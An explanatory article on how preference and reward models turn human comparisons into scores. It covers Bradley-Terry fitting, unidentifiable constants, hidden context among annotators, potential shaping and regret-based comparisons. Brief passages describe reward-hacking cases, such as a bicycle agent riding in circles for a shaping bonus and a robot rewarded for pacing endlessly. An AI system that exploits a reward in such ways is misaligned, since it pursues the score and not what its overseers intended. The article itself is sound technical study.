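# Fitting one preference score when several unlabelled reward functions lie behind the data

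## How a preference model turns comparisons into one score

A preference model is a program trained on records of which of two outcomes somebody chose. It gives each outcome a single number, its score. Preference models became a standard part of building chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the chatbot towards responses with high scores. Practitioners usually call the preference model a reward model. The mathematics assumes that one underlying set of values produced all the choices. In practice, the choices come from many people, often using more than one standard, and the dataset rarely includes information about whose values or which standard applied.

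### Why comparisons replaced hand-written rewards

A reward function is a rule that assigns each outcome a value for some person or objective. In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that takes actions) receives rewards from this function and gradually changes its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more. This works very well when an engineer can write the reward function down, such as the score in a game or low energy use for a machine controller.

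Most of what people want from a machine doesn't come with a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a simple formula that roughly captures "clean" often satisfies the formula without doing what the person wanted. But people can recognise a clean table. So the researchers showed people pairs of video clips of a simulated agent, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers and trained the agent on it while continuing to collect comparisons. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips. On eight robotics tasks that had a known reward, hidden from the agent, training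 with 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary training on the true reward.

Christiano and colleagues found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, such as marks out of ten. They also tested both kinds of feedback using an artificial judge with access to the true reward. On the robotics tasks, fitting comparisons worked much better than fitting the judge's totals, probably because the totals varied so much in scale. On Atari games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. The case for comparisons is therefore practical, since a comparison holds less information than two trustworthy scores would.

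The difficulty is even clearer with language. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his RLHF Book, Lambert presents two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better, a question nobody has a formula to answer. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers now train on the result of that check. Lambert describes preference learning as just one part of post-training, the stages that follow a language model's initial training on text. Developers still usually use comparisons for qualities such as tone and clarity.

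### Fitting the scores

The paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes a procedure that many later developers followed. A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons. The researchers then removed a language model's final word-prediction layer and trained the model to output a single score, r(x, y), for response y to prompt x.

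Something has to connect scores to choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two responses A and B to the prompt x, it sets

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns the difference between two scores into the probability that A is preferred. Equal scores give 50%, and a large lead for A gives nearly 100%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting how often one player beats another from the difference in their ratings.

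Training looks for the scores under which the recorded choices were most probable. Each comparison contributes a loss of

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as it can. Suppose people choose A over B 80% of the time. A gap of zero between the scores costs 0.69 per comparison on average. A gap of 3 costs 0.65, hardly better, because it predicts A 95% of the time and pays heavily for the 20% of choices that go to B. The minimum lies where the predicted rate equals the observed one, σ(gap) = 0.8, which gives a gap of ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, about 1.39, and a loss of 0.50.

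If people also choose B over a third response C 80% of the time, B leads C by another 1.39, so A leads C by 2.77. Because the model gives each response only one score, it must then predict that people will choose A over C 94% of the time, whether or not anyone compared the two.

A single choice is ordinal information, which gives only an order. Cardinal information also gives the size of the differences. Although the gap of 1.39 looks cardinal, its size comes entirely from how often people chose B and the assumption that such choices follow the logistic curve. If everyone had always chosen A, the loss would have kept falling as the gap grew, so the data would not have determined the gap's size. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a penalty on large scores to its analysis because the loss may otherwise have no minimum.

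### The constant that comparisons leave open

Only differences enter the formula, so the overall level of the scores is arbitrary. Take any quantity c(x) that depends on the prompt alone and add it to every score for that prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Adding the same constant to every score changes neither the predicted choices nor the loss. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that pairwise data identify only differences in reward. Developers therefore set the overall level of the scores by convention. The InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that responses written by the contractors averaged zero.

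This does no harm when training optimises the policy separately for each prompt. The policy only has to choose among responses to x, and c(x) lifts all of them equally. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove as much for the usual training objective, which rewards high scores and penalises drift from a starting model. The optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to

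(its probability under the starting model) × exp(r(x, y)/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Adding c(x) multiplies every one of these weights by the same factor, exp(c(x)/β), which drops out once the probabilities have to sum to one. Their own method relies on this cancellation. It trains the language model on comparisons directly, with no separate preference model, and it can do so because the one term that is too expensive to compute depends only on the prompt. A newer family of methods scores a group of responses to one prompt and measures each against the group's mean. There too the constant vanishes, as *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) points out, since it moves the mean by exactly as much as it moves each score.

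The constant matters when someone compares scores across prompts. Say two responses to one prompt score 3 and 1, and two responses to another score 2 and 0. A developer who keeps the best two of the four keeps one from each prompt. If we add 5 to both scores for the second prompt, the developer keeps both of its responses and neither of the first prompt's, though no predicted choice within a prompt has changed. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured the effect of this kind of shift in *Poolwise*. They took six released preference models and subtracted from each score the average score of reference responses to the same prompt, then kept the top 30% of a pool of responses. The subtraction left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but the mean helpfulness of the selected responses, as judged by human raters, fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The largest drop came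 from a model trained on pairs, so its scores apparently carried some real information about level, even though the pairwise loss doesn't penalise a wrong level. Fitting scores to human ratings does penalise a wrong level, so it determines the constant.

### Several rewards and no label

The model described so far assumes that a single reward function produces all the choices. Nathan Lambert, then working on RLHF at Hugging Face, questioned that assumption on 27 March 2023 in a post on his newsletter Interconnects, "The implicit dynamics of optimizing costs vs. rewards vs. preferences". He observed that engineers write cost functions and that games or environments supply rewards, and that both are fixed, so the same action in the same situation earns the same number. Human preferences are not fixed in this way, and he compared fitting a scalar to them with training in "a multi-reward environment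 with no labels on which reward function is active".

Fitting a preference model is like playing a video game that keeps switching between several scoring rules without telling the player which is in force. The player must still learn one estimate of what each move is worth. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes preference modelling as at best a compression of many rewards into one function. It classes the idea that one model can represent many users as a presumption, meaning a common practice rather than an explicit premise backed by theory. A theorem in economics justifies a single utility, but its axioms need not hold for pooled choices. A slide in Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists what goes into the one score: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length, as well as the annotator's psychology and culture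 and the interface on the screen.

The analogy is a good one, but it treats two losses of information as one. First, the data don't record which reward function was active. Second, they contain choices instead of reward values. The player in the imaginary game at least sees points, whereas someone fitting a preference model sees only that A beat B, and so has less information than the analogy suggests.

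A small example shows how the two differ. A type is a group of people, or a criterion, with a single reward function. Half of the data comes from a type for which A is worth 3 and B is worth 1, and the other half comes from a type for which A is worth 1 and B is worth 2. The results below for the four possible settings assume unlimited data and choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model within each type.

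| | Active reward labelled | Active reward unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Both reward functions in full: A 3, B 1 and A 1, B 2 | The average reward: A 2, B 1.5 |
| Comparisons | The difference within each type: A ahead by 2, B ahead by 1 | One blended difference: A ahead by 0.30 |

Losing only the label or only the values is fairly mild. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary least-squares regression on unlabelled values converges to the mean reward over all types, weighted by how common each type is. The mixture is also still visible without labels, because A receives both 3s and 1s, though which of A's values belongs with which of B's remains unknown. If only the values are lost, labelled comparisons still show that the two types disagree and by how much, and only the constant is missing.

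The first type chooses A 88% of the time and the second 27%, so pooling equal numbers of their comparisons without labels gives A a 57.5% win rate. The fitted gap is then ln(0.575/0.425), or about 0.30, whereas the difference in average reward is 0.5. A population with a single reward function and a true gap of 0.30 would also produce 57.5%, so comparisons of this pair alone can't reveal the mixture. With more outcomes, and pairs drawn evenly, the fitted scores follow the order of the Borda count, the average probability that an outcome is chosen over the others. That order can differ from the order of average reward.

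### Where hidden context comes from

Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affected a choice but is not in the model's input. The most obvious source is that annotators disagree about what makes a response good, and developers merge their choices without recording who made them. Even one person's choices can have hidden context, if that person judges some pairs by helpfulness and others by safety and the merged file doesn't record which. Preferences may also depend on circumstances such as the day of the week or the month of the year, while the model receives only the text. Lambert and colleagues mention that labelling many examples in a row can also shift a person's preferences, although training treats the examples as independent.

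Siththaranjan and colleagues also count error as hidden context, which is convenient for their proofs but blurs the practical distinction between error and other kinds of hidden context. This difficulty had already appeared in early work on language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even between labellers who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

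An agreement rate like that could result from noise or from differences in people's values. Suppose all the contractors shared one reward function and each picked the better response 84% of the time. Two of them would then agree on about 0.84² + 0.16² of the pairs, or 73%. Now suppose instead that nobody made mistakes, but on each pair 84% of people truly preferred one response and 16% the other. Two people drawn at random would agree just as often.

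## Comparing an agent's paths when there is only one reward

Suppose one person with one fixed reward function makes every comparison, and the number of comparisons is unlimited. There is then no hidden context, but the comparisons can still fail to determine what an agent should do, as a simple example with a corridor shows.

A robot stands in a corridor, three steps from the exit. It can step towards the exit or away from it, and the task ends when it gets out. Each step earns −1, except a step into the puddle at the far end, five steps from the exit, which earns −2. The best policy is to walk straight out, which earns a total of −3. A person watches pairs of short clips, adds up the reward in each and chooses between them as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. In one clip the robot takes two steps towards the exit (−2). In the other it takes two steps away and lands in the puddle (−3). The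 person chooses the first clip 73% of the time.

If we now add 2 to the reward for every step, an ordinary step is worth +1 and a step into the puddle 0. The clips total +2 and +1, so the gap is still 1 and the person still chooses the first clip 73% of the time. The probability stays the same for any two clips of equal length, because adding c to each of n steps raises both totals by cn. But a robot that earns +1 per step does best by walking back and forth for ever and never leaving.

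The constant c(x) did no harm to a chatbot's policy, because the policy can't change the prompt. But the robot chooses how many steps to take, and so how often the constant is added to its reward. Comparisons between clips of different lengths show the constant's effect. If one clip shows two steps of walking back and forth and the other shows four, the person picks the shorter clip 88% of the time when each step is worth −1, and 12% of the time when each step is worth +1.

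### Changes to the reward that leave the data unchanged

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) works out this kind of ambiguity for many sources of data. It treats a data source as a function f that takes a reward function R and returns the data R would produce in unlimited supply. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish R₁ from R₂. The ambiguity of the source is the set of changes to R that leave f(R) unchanged. For comparisons between clips of equal length, adding a constant to the reward at every step is one such change.

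Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the developer wants to derive from the reward, such as the set of optimal policies. Call this g(R). The ambiguity is harmless if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). The same test ranks data sources. Source A is at least as informative as source B if every change to the reward that alters B's data also alters A's. Some pairs can't be ranked because each source reveals changes that the other doesn't, and combining such a pair reduces the ambiguity. Processing the data never reduces it, since anything computed from f(R) inherits all of its ambiguity.

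One change turns up again and again in their results. Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s the agent can be in, with zero for states that end the task. It then changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of a reward for each step the agent has to wait for it. In the corridor, γ is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, and the potential is −2 times the distance to the exit. The reward for a step towards the exit changes from −1 to +1, and the reward for a step away changes from −1 to −3. The total reward for the direct route rises from −3 to +3, and the total for a route with one step back and four forward rises from −5 to +1. Both gain 6, as does every other route from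 the same starting point to the exit, because the potentials of the states in between cancel. The robot should still walk straight out.

So adding 1 for every step towards the exit is safe if each step back subtracts 1, but adding 1 for every step in either direction reverses the task by rewarding longer paths. Bonuses that lack this balance have misled real learning systems. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 1998 bicycle simulation in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles to collect the bonus.

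Adding a constant c to the reward at every step, as in the corridor example, is also potential shaping if the task never ends. The potential is Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, and what the agent should do stays the same. If the task has an exit, adding c is no longer potential shaping, because the potential at the exit must be zero.

### What each kind of comparison determines

Skalse and colleagues prove separate results for segments (stretches of a path of any length) and for whole paths that begin at a starting state. They also separate noisy choices, which follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known noise level, from noiseless ones, in which the person always picks the path with the larger total reward. They also consider choices between lotteries, which are probability distributions over paths, where the person compares the average total reward of each.

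| What the person compares | Changes to the reward that unlimited choices can't reveal |
|---|---|
| Segments, noisy choices | Only the rewards for steps that can never happen |
| Whole paths, noisy choices | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and the rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Segments, noiseless choices | At least multiplication by a positive number; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of single-step rewards and leaves zero at zero |
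| Whole paths, noiseless choices | At least the same shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and the rewards for unreachable steps; possibly more |
| Lotteries over whole paths | The same shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and the rewards for unreachable steps |

Comparing segments reveals potential shaping because their endpoints vary. For example, one clip might show the robot walking two steps towards the exit, and another might show it stepping back once and returning. Under the original reward both clips total −2, so the person is indifferent. After the shaping described above, they total +2 and −2, and the person picks the first clip 98% of the time. Someone who compares only complete routes to the exit would make the same choices under both rewards.

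Noisy choices between segments determine the reward completely, at least for steps that can happen. The theorem allows the person to compare a single step with an empty segment, which is worth exactly zero. If the person chooses the step with probability p, and the noise level is the standard one, the step's reward must be ln(p/(1 − p)). A step chosen over the empty segment 27% of the time is worth about −1. Comparing a step with an empty segment is the extreme case of unequal lengths, and it fixes the constant that equal lengths leave free. The comparison is slightly artificial, though, because it's hard to picture the clip a person would watch for an empty segment. Restricting the lengths of the segments could bring back some of the ambiguity.

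Surprisingly, the table shows that noisy choices are more informative than noiseless ones. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example that shows why. An agent can take a safe action worth 0, or a gamble that wins W or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if W is 11, so the agent should take it, but −0.5 if W is 9, so the agent should not. Someone who compares the outcomes without error ranks winning first, safety second and losing last in both cases, so their choices don't show which action is better.

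Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rate of mistakes depends on the size of the gap in reward, so noisy choices would eventually reveal W, though this could take a long time. With these numbers, the person chooses the safe outcome over the win 17 times in a million if W is 11 and 123 times in a million if W is 9. If all the rewards are divided by ten, the difference becomes easy to measure, because the person then chooses the win 75% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second. A lottery makes noise unnecessary. If the person chooses between the gamble itself and the safe outcome, a single reliable answer settles which action is better.

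Knox and colleagues ran simulations with gambles of this sort, using 3,000 comparisons in each of ten small grid worlds. When the gamble's reward was either 1,000 or −50, a reward function fitted to choices between outcomes never led to near-optimal behaviour, even when the choices were noisy. With gaps that large, almost every choice goes to the better outcome, so there is very little noise to learn from. When the gamble's reward was either 100 or −1,000, the fitted function led to near-optimal behaviour in all ten worlds if the choices were noisy, and in none if they were noiseless.

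Noise helps only if it has exactly the assumed form. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of decision noise would not reveal the size of the gaps. Whether people's own inconsistencies reveal it is a separate question.

### When people judge by summed reward

Most methods for learning from clips assume that people compare the summed reward in each, as the person in the corridor did. Knox and colleagues prove that this assumption can leave the optimal policy undetermined in three situations. One is when people choose without noise, as in the gamble. The same problem can arise without chance. Suppose an agent can leave a room directly for a reward of −2, or by a detour of two steps. The detour is better if each of its steps gives −0.5, but worse if each gives −1.5. In both cases, a person who compares single steps without error ranks each step of the detour above the direct exit,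 so these choices don't show which route is better.

The corridor example shows another failure, which affects any task whose length depends on what the agent does. Noise does not help, because the constant cancels out of the choice probabilities. Many tasks end when the agent succeeds or fails, so the problem is common in practice. Researchers have often avoided it by making every episode the same length or by normalising the learned rewards, usually without stating what this assumes about the person's values.

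The remaining failure concerns the discount factor, γ. If each clip is a single step, the person's choices can show that one reward is larger than another by 2, but not how much a delay reduces a reward's value. Even a developer who knew that the rewards were 1 and 3 would need γ to work out whether an agent should take 1 now or wait a step for 3. The agent should wait if γ is above one third and otherwise shouldn't. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that γ is known.

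Most of these difficulties have so far not affected language models, because developers usually treat a whole response as a single step that ends the task. The policy therefore cannot exploit the number of steps, and there is no later reward to discount. A model that takes a long series of actions faces problems much more like the robot's.

### When people judge by regret

People may not compare paths by summing their rewards. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it avoids a likely crash and is only scraped. The first clip has the higher summed reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would surely prefer the second.

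They propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible. Write V\*(s) for the most reward an agent can expect to collect from state s onwards. When actions have certain results, the regret of a clip is

V\*(start) − (summed reward + V\*(end)),

and the person is more likely to choose the clip with less of it, again by a logistic curve. In the corridor with −1 per step, V\* is −3 where the robot starts. Two steps towards the exit have a regret of −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0. A step back and a return have a regret of −3 − (−2 − 3) = 2. A person who sums rewards is indifferent between these clips, but a person who judges by regret picks the first 88% of the time. If steps were worth +1, neither clip would contain a mistake, since the robot is still inside and can go on collecting, and the person would be indifferent. Clips of equal length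 now separate the two rewards.

When results depend on luck, the full definition compares V\*(s) with the expected value of the action the agent took. Buying a lottery ticket therefore counts as a poor decision even in a clip where the ticket wins.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, whether or not the comparisons are noisy. Regret is never negative, and a segment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal. The segments the person ranks highest are therefore the optimal ones, and together they contain every optimal action in every state.

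The theorem seems less impressive once we notice that anyone who judges by regret must already know the best course of action from every state, and that the comparisons simply pass that knowledge on. The researchers acknowledge this assumption and expect it to hold less well where people have little expertise. It is harmless for a robot in a corridor, but when the developer wants an agent to do a task better than people can, it means assuming that people already know much of the solution.

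They tested the theories on people with a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and paid for every move. The researchers taught these values to participants recruited online, then collected 1,812 usable comparisons of three-step clips from 50 people. They scored each theory by its average loss in predicting the choices, where guessing 50% every time gives 0.69. Summed reward scored 0.62 and regret 0.57. A more flexible formula, which learned its own weights for the parts of regret, reached 0.55. It gave the value of the end state nearly the same weight as the summed reward, but the value of the start state only about half as much. So people did consider more than the reward in the clip, but they gave the start state less weight than the regret formula does.

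The constant mattered a great deal in this experiment. The first 1,437 comparisons contained no pairs in which the task ended at different times, so they couldn't show whether an extra move was good or bad. A reward fitted to them under the summed-reward assumption produced a policy that scored −12.7, on a scale where random moves score 0 and perfect play scores 1, while the regret assumption gave 0.999. After the researchers added more comparisons, including pairs of clips that ended at different times, both assumptions led to near-optimal play. When they removed only the pairs with early endings, the score under the summed-reward assumption returned to −12.7.

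A drawback of the repair is that it treats the time after the task ends as worth exactly zero. A person who thinks the van could go on to another paying job might disagree.

Regret's better fit to human choices may also depend on how researchers ask for those choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) could move people's choices towards either summed reward or regret by showing that number beside each clip, or by teaching people to calculate it. When they taught people in one game and tested them in another, the training in summed reward carried over but the training in regret did not, probably because it had tired people out. They also point out that in games without chance, regret is identical to a simpler quantity, the change in expected total reward between the start and end of the clip. The delivery game involved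 no chance, so we can't tell from the original data whether people were judging decisions or outcomes.

In simulations by Knox and colleagues, wrongly assuming that people chose by summed reward did less damage than wrongly assuming that they chose by regret. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) gives an example in which wrongly assuming regret produces a misaligned reward. It proposes that people add to the summed reward their own estimate of what will follow. Summed reward is a special case of this model, so a learner that uses the model still gets the right answer if people were only summing. Researchers have not settled on any of these models. *SP3O* (2026) adds another, between summed reward and regret, and notes that most work still assumes summed reward.

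### Using the reward in a new environment

For many purposes this ambiguity doesn't matter. Noisy choices between whole paths are enough to find an optimal policy for the environment in which the person compared them, and so are choices between lotteries over paths. Potential shaping changes the rewards but not which policy is optimal, and the reward for a step that the agent can never reach has no effect on the optimal policy. Noiseless choices aren't enough, because they reveal only the order of the outcomes, which doesn't determine which gambles to take.

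Data from one environment may not determine what an agent should do in another. Skalse and colleagues prove this for data that depend on the reward only through the expected value of each action. If an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, then for any value one picks, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that value in the new environment. For example, suppose a robot crossing an icy path is equally likely to stay upright or fall. One reward function gives +1 for staying upright and −1 for falling, and another gives 0 for both. Crossing has an expected value of 0 under both, so the robot behaves identically. On a dry path, where it stays upright 90% of the time, crossing is worth 0.8 under the first reward function and still 0 under the second. A robot with an alternative worth 0.5 should therefore cross under the first but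 not the second.

Demonstrations of good behaviour and comparisons by regret both fall under this result, because an agent's policy depends only on the expected values of its actions. Comparisons by summed reward do not, because the person sees whether the robot fell and judges the clip accordingly. Regret is therefore better for finding the right policy in the current environment, but its guarantee doesn't extend to other environments. Comparisons by summed reward can carry over to a new environment if they are noisy in the right way and include clips of different lengths, but neither kind of comparison gives information about steps that become possible only in the new environment.

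The result relies on rewards that depend on the state the agent reaches as well as the action it takes. It also describes the worst reward that fits the data, and a learning algorithm's inductive biases may well lead to a better one.

### Choosing among rewards that fit equally well

These theorems, from 2022 and 2023, assume that the data come from the process the learner models. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop that assumption for demonstrations and work out how far a demonstrator can depart from the standard models of behaviour before the inferred reward is wrong. Other work since then addresses what to do when several rewards fit the data and no more data will be available.

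Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the earlier test gives only a yes or a no. It labels a problem unsafe if any two rewards that fit the data lead to different results, even when the difference is tiny. They instead collect all the rewards that fit, which they call the feasible set. For each decision, they find the largest loss under any reward in the set, then choose the decision for which that loss is smallest.

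The paper's example is a three-lane road on which an agent meets balls, squares and triangles. A simulated person, Alice, values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task is to estimate how much more she likes a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left, and the true answer is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback leave a feasible set in which the answer could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. The usual practice of picking any reward that fits could be wrong by up to 1.64, twice as much. Because the range includes zero, the feedback hasn't established which policy Alice prefers, and the main benefit of the method here is that it shows the developer this.

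Planning for the worst case can make an agent too cautious. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prefer a kind of average when carrying behaviour from demonstrations into a new environment. They show that planning with the average reward of a bounded part of the feasible set gives the best average result over the rewards in it. This average depends on how likely each reward is assumed to be. Treating all rewards between −1 and +1 as equally likely makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration, so they construct a different starting assumption that treats policies evenly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) selects the reward that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a policy known to be bad. This excludes the reward that is equal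 everywhere, which is useless because it makes all behaviour optimal and so fits any demonstration.

Researchers have also applied the worst-case approach to rewards that are wrong rather than incomplete. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against the least favourable reward among those with a given correlation to the developer's reward.

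*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a small worst-case loss over one set of options generally gives no guarantee for another set, whereas a close estimate of the person's values still applies to the new set. Getting that estimate depends more on choosing the right comparisons than on collecting many. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) measured how much of the space of possible rewards remained possible after feedback from different grid layouts. The layout mattered more than the amount of feedback because it determined which features of the reward the available paths could set against each other.

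## A medical error against a spelling mistake

Developers usually collect comparisons one prompt at a time but train a single model to answer every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use a small example to show how this can go wrong. Two models answer three prompts. Model A answers a medical question correctly where model B makes a dangerous error, while B has slightly better spelling and style on the other two prompts. Someone who compares the responses chooses B's twice and A's once, so B looks like the better model. But if this person values the correct medical answer at 100 and each improvement in spelling and style at 0.2, replacing B with A would gain 100 and lose only 0.4.

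Each choice enters the dataset as one win, with no record of how strongly the person preferred that response. The same person made all three choices with one fixed reward function, so hidden context isn't the problem.

### Two people who make the same choices

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the most preferred model from comparisons like these. The proof needs only two prompts, and two people who agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. For example:

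| | Gain from A's answer to the medical prompt | Gain from B's answer to the spelling prompt | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 100 | 0.2 | A |
| Second person | 1 | 5 | B |

Both people choose A's medical answer and B's spelling, no matter how many times they are asked. Their datasets are identical, so a training method must return the same model for both, and that model is wrong for one of them. This is true of RLHF, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and any other method that uses only these data.

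The same point can be put as a formula. Two reward functions rank all possible models in the same way exactly when

r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x),

where a is a positive number. The term b(x) is the harmless constant for each prompt that comparisons never reveal. But a has to be the same for every prompt. If we multiply the rewards for the medical prompt by 500 and leave the others alone, no choice within a prompt changes, but the best model may.

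If the developer could combine A's medical answer with B's spelling, the direction of each preference would be enough. Real training is more constrained, because a model has a limited number of parameters and the penalty on drifting from the starting model limits the total change across all prompts. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO training run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. Whitfill and Slocum attribute this to trade-offs between prompts, though ordinary overfitting could also explain some of it.

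The theorem also covers only choices between two responses to the same prompt. Other choices would distinguish the two people in the table. A developer could ask each of them which of the two models they prefer overall, or which of the two corrections matters more. The answers would still be choices, with no numbers attached. Comparing whole models could be slow, though, as Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a labeller might need weeks to decide between two commercial chatbots.

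### What choice frequencies measure

The proof assumes that people always choose the response they value more. The obvious objection is that real people are inconsistent, and that under the Bradley-Terry model their degree of inconsistency shows how much more they value one response than the other. The theorem that noisy comparisons determine an agent's reward depends on this relationship.

However, the information about size comes from the assumed noise. Suppose 99% of people notice the medical error and choose the correct answer, and 99% do the same with a spelling mistake. Both gaps are then ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. Over the three prompts, the fitted scores credit A with 4.6 and B with 9.2, so training favours B. The frequencies measure how reliably people can tell which response is better, not how much the difference matters to them.

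The values in the example don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. With a gap of 0.2, people would choose the better spelling only 55% of the time. We could scale up the values until the spelling gap is 4.6, but the medical gap is 500 times as large, so it would become 2,300. Nobody would ever choose the dangerous answer, and no feasible number of comparisons could distinguish a gap of 2,300 from a gap of 50.

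Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write the problem into the choice formula by letting the amount of noise q(x) differ between prompts:

P(A chosen over B) = σ((r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / q(x)).

If we double both the reward gap and the noise for one prompt, the choice probability stays the same. So even if we knew the choice frequencies exactly, each prompt would still have an undetermined multiplier, and the best model can depend on those multipliers.

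Developers rarely have the frequencies, because most datasets contain each pair only once. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that this makes it hard to infer the strength of a preference from choices alone. A single choice is compatible with any gap. In practice, the preference model generalises between pairs, in effect treating similar ones as repetitions. If correct spelling wins 99% of the many pairs that differ only in spelling, the model learns a gap of about 4.6 for all of them.

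### When people miss the difference

So far the medical error has been easy to see. If the dangerous answer is fluent and confident, many people may miss the error, and the frequencies become more misleading. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this with two additions to the Bradley-Terry formula:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = default + attention × (difference in reward).

P is the chance of choosing A over B, and the rewards are the values people would give the responses after considering everything relevant. Attention measures how well people detect the difference in this pair. The default is a tendency to choose one response for some other reason, such as its format or position on the screen. If the default is zero and attention is 1 for every pair, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

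Suppose the medical gap is 100 but attention is only 0.002. The product is 0.2, so people choose the correct answer 55% of the time. If the spelling gap is 0.2 and attention is 23, the product is 4.6 and people choose the correct spelling 99% of the time. A preference model fitted to these choices gives the spelling mistake a gap 23 times as large as the medical error's. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, though both produce choices near 50%.

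Xing proves that choice frequencies cannot separate reward, attention and defaults. Take any rewards at all and any levels of attention. For each pair, set

default = ln(P / (1 − P)) − attention × (difference in reward),

and the model reproduces the observed frequencies exactly. Ruling out defaults helps less than one might hope. Any rewards that put each compared pair in the order the majority chose will still fit, as long as attention can vary between pairs, so the sizes of the gaps remain completely free. More labels can't help, because the proof already assumes that we know the frequencies exactly.

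This model is very permissive because it allows a separate default and level of attention for every pair. If attention were the same everywhere and there were no defaults, the Bradley-Terry fit would recover the rewards up to a common scale. But uneven attention can change the ranking of the rewards as well as distort their sizes. In one of Xing's examples, A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and the majority is right about every pair. People choose A over B and A over C 60% of the time each, but they choose B over C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. If each pair appears equally often, the fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the fit ranks B above A because B beats C much more often than A does.

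Evidence that this happens in real data is suggestive at best. Xing analysed 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. The votes departed only slightly from the best single set of scores, but by more than sampling error would explain (p = 0.008). Uneven attention would produce such a pattern, but Xing notes that pooling many prompts and voters could too.

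### Putting a price on an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask people for the size of the difference. A labeller picks the better of two responses and then states the most they would pay to receive it instead of the worse one. If the labeller states w, training looks for scores that minimise

(r(x, better) − r(x, worse) − w)².

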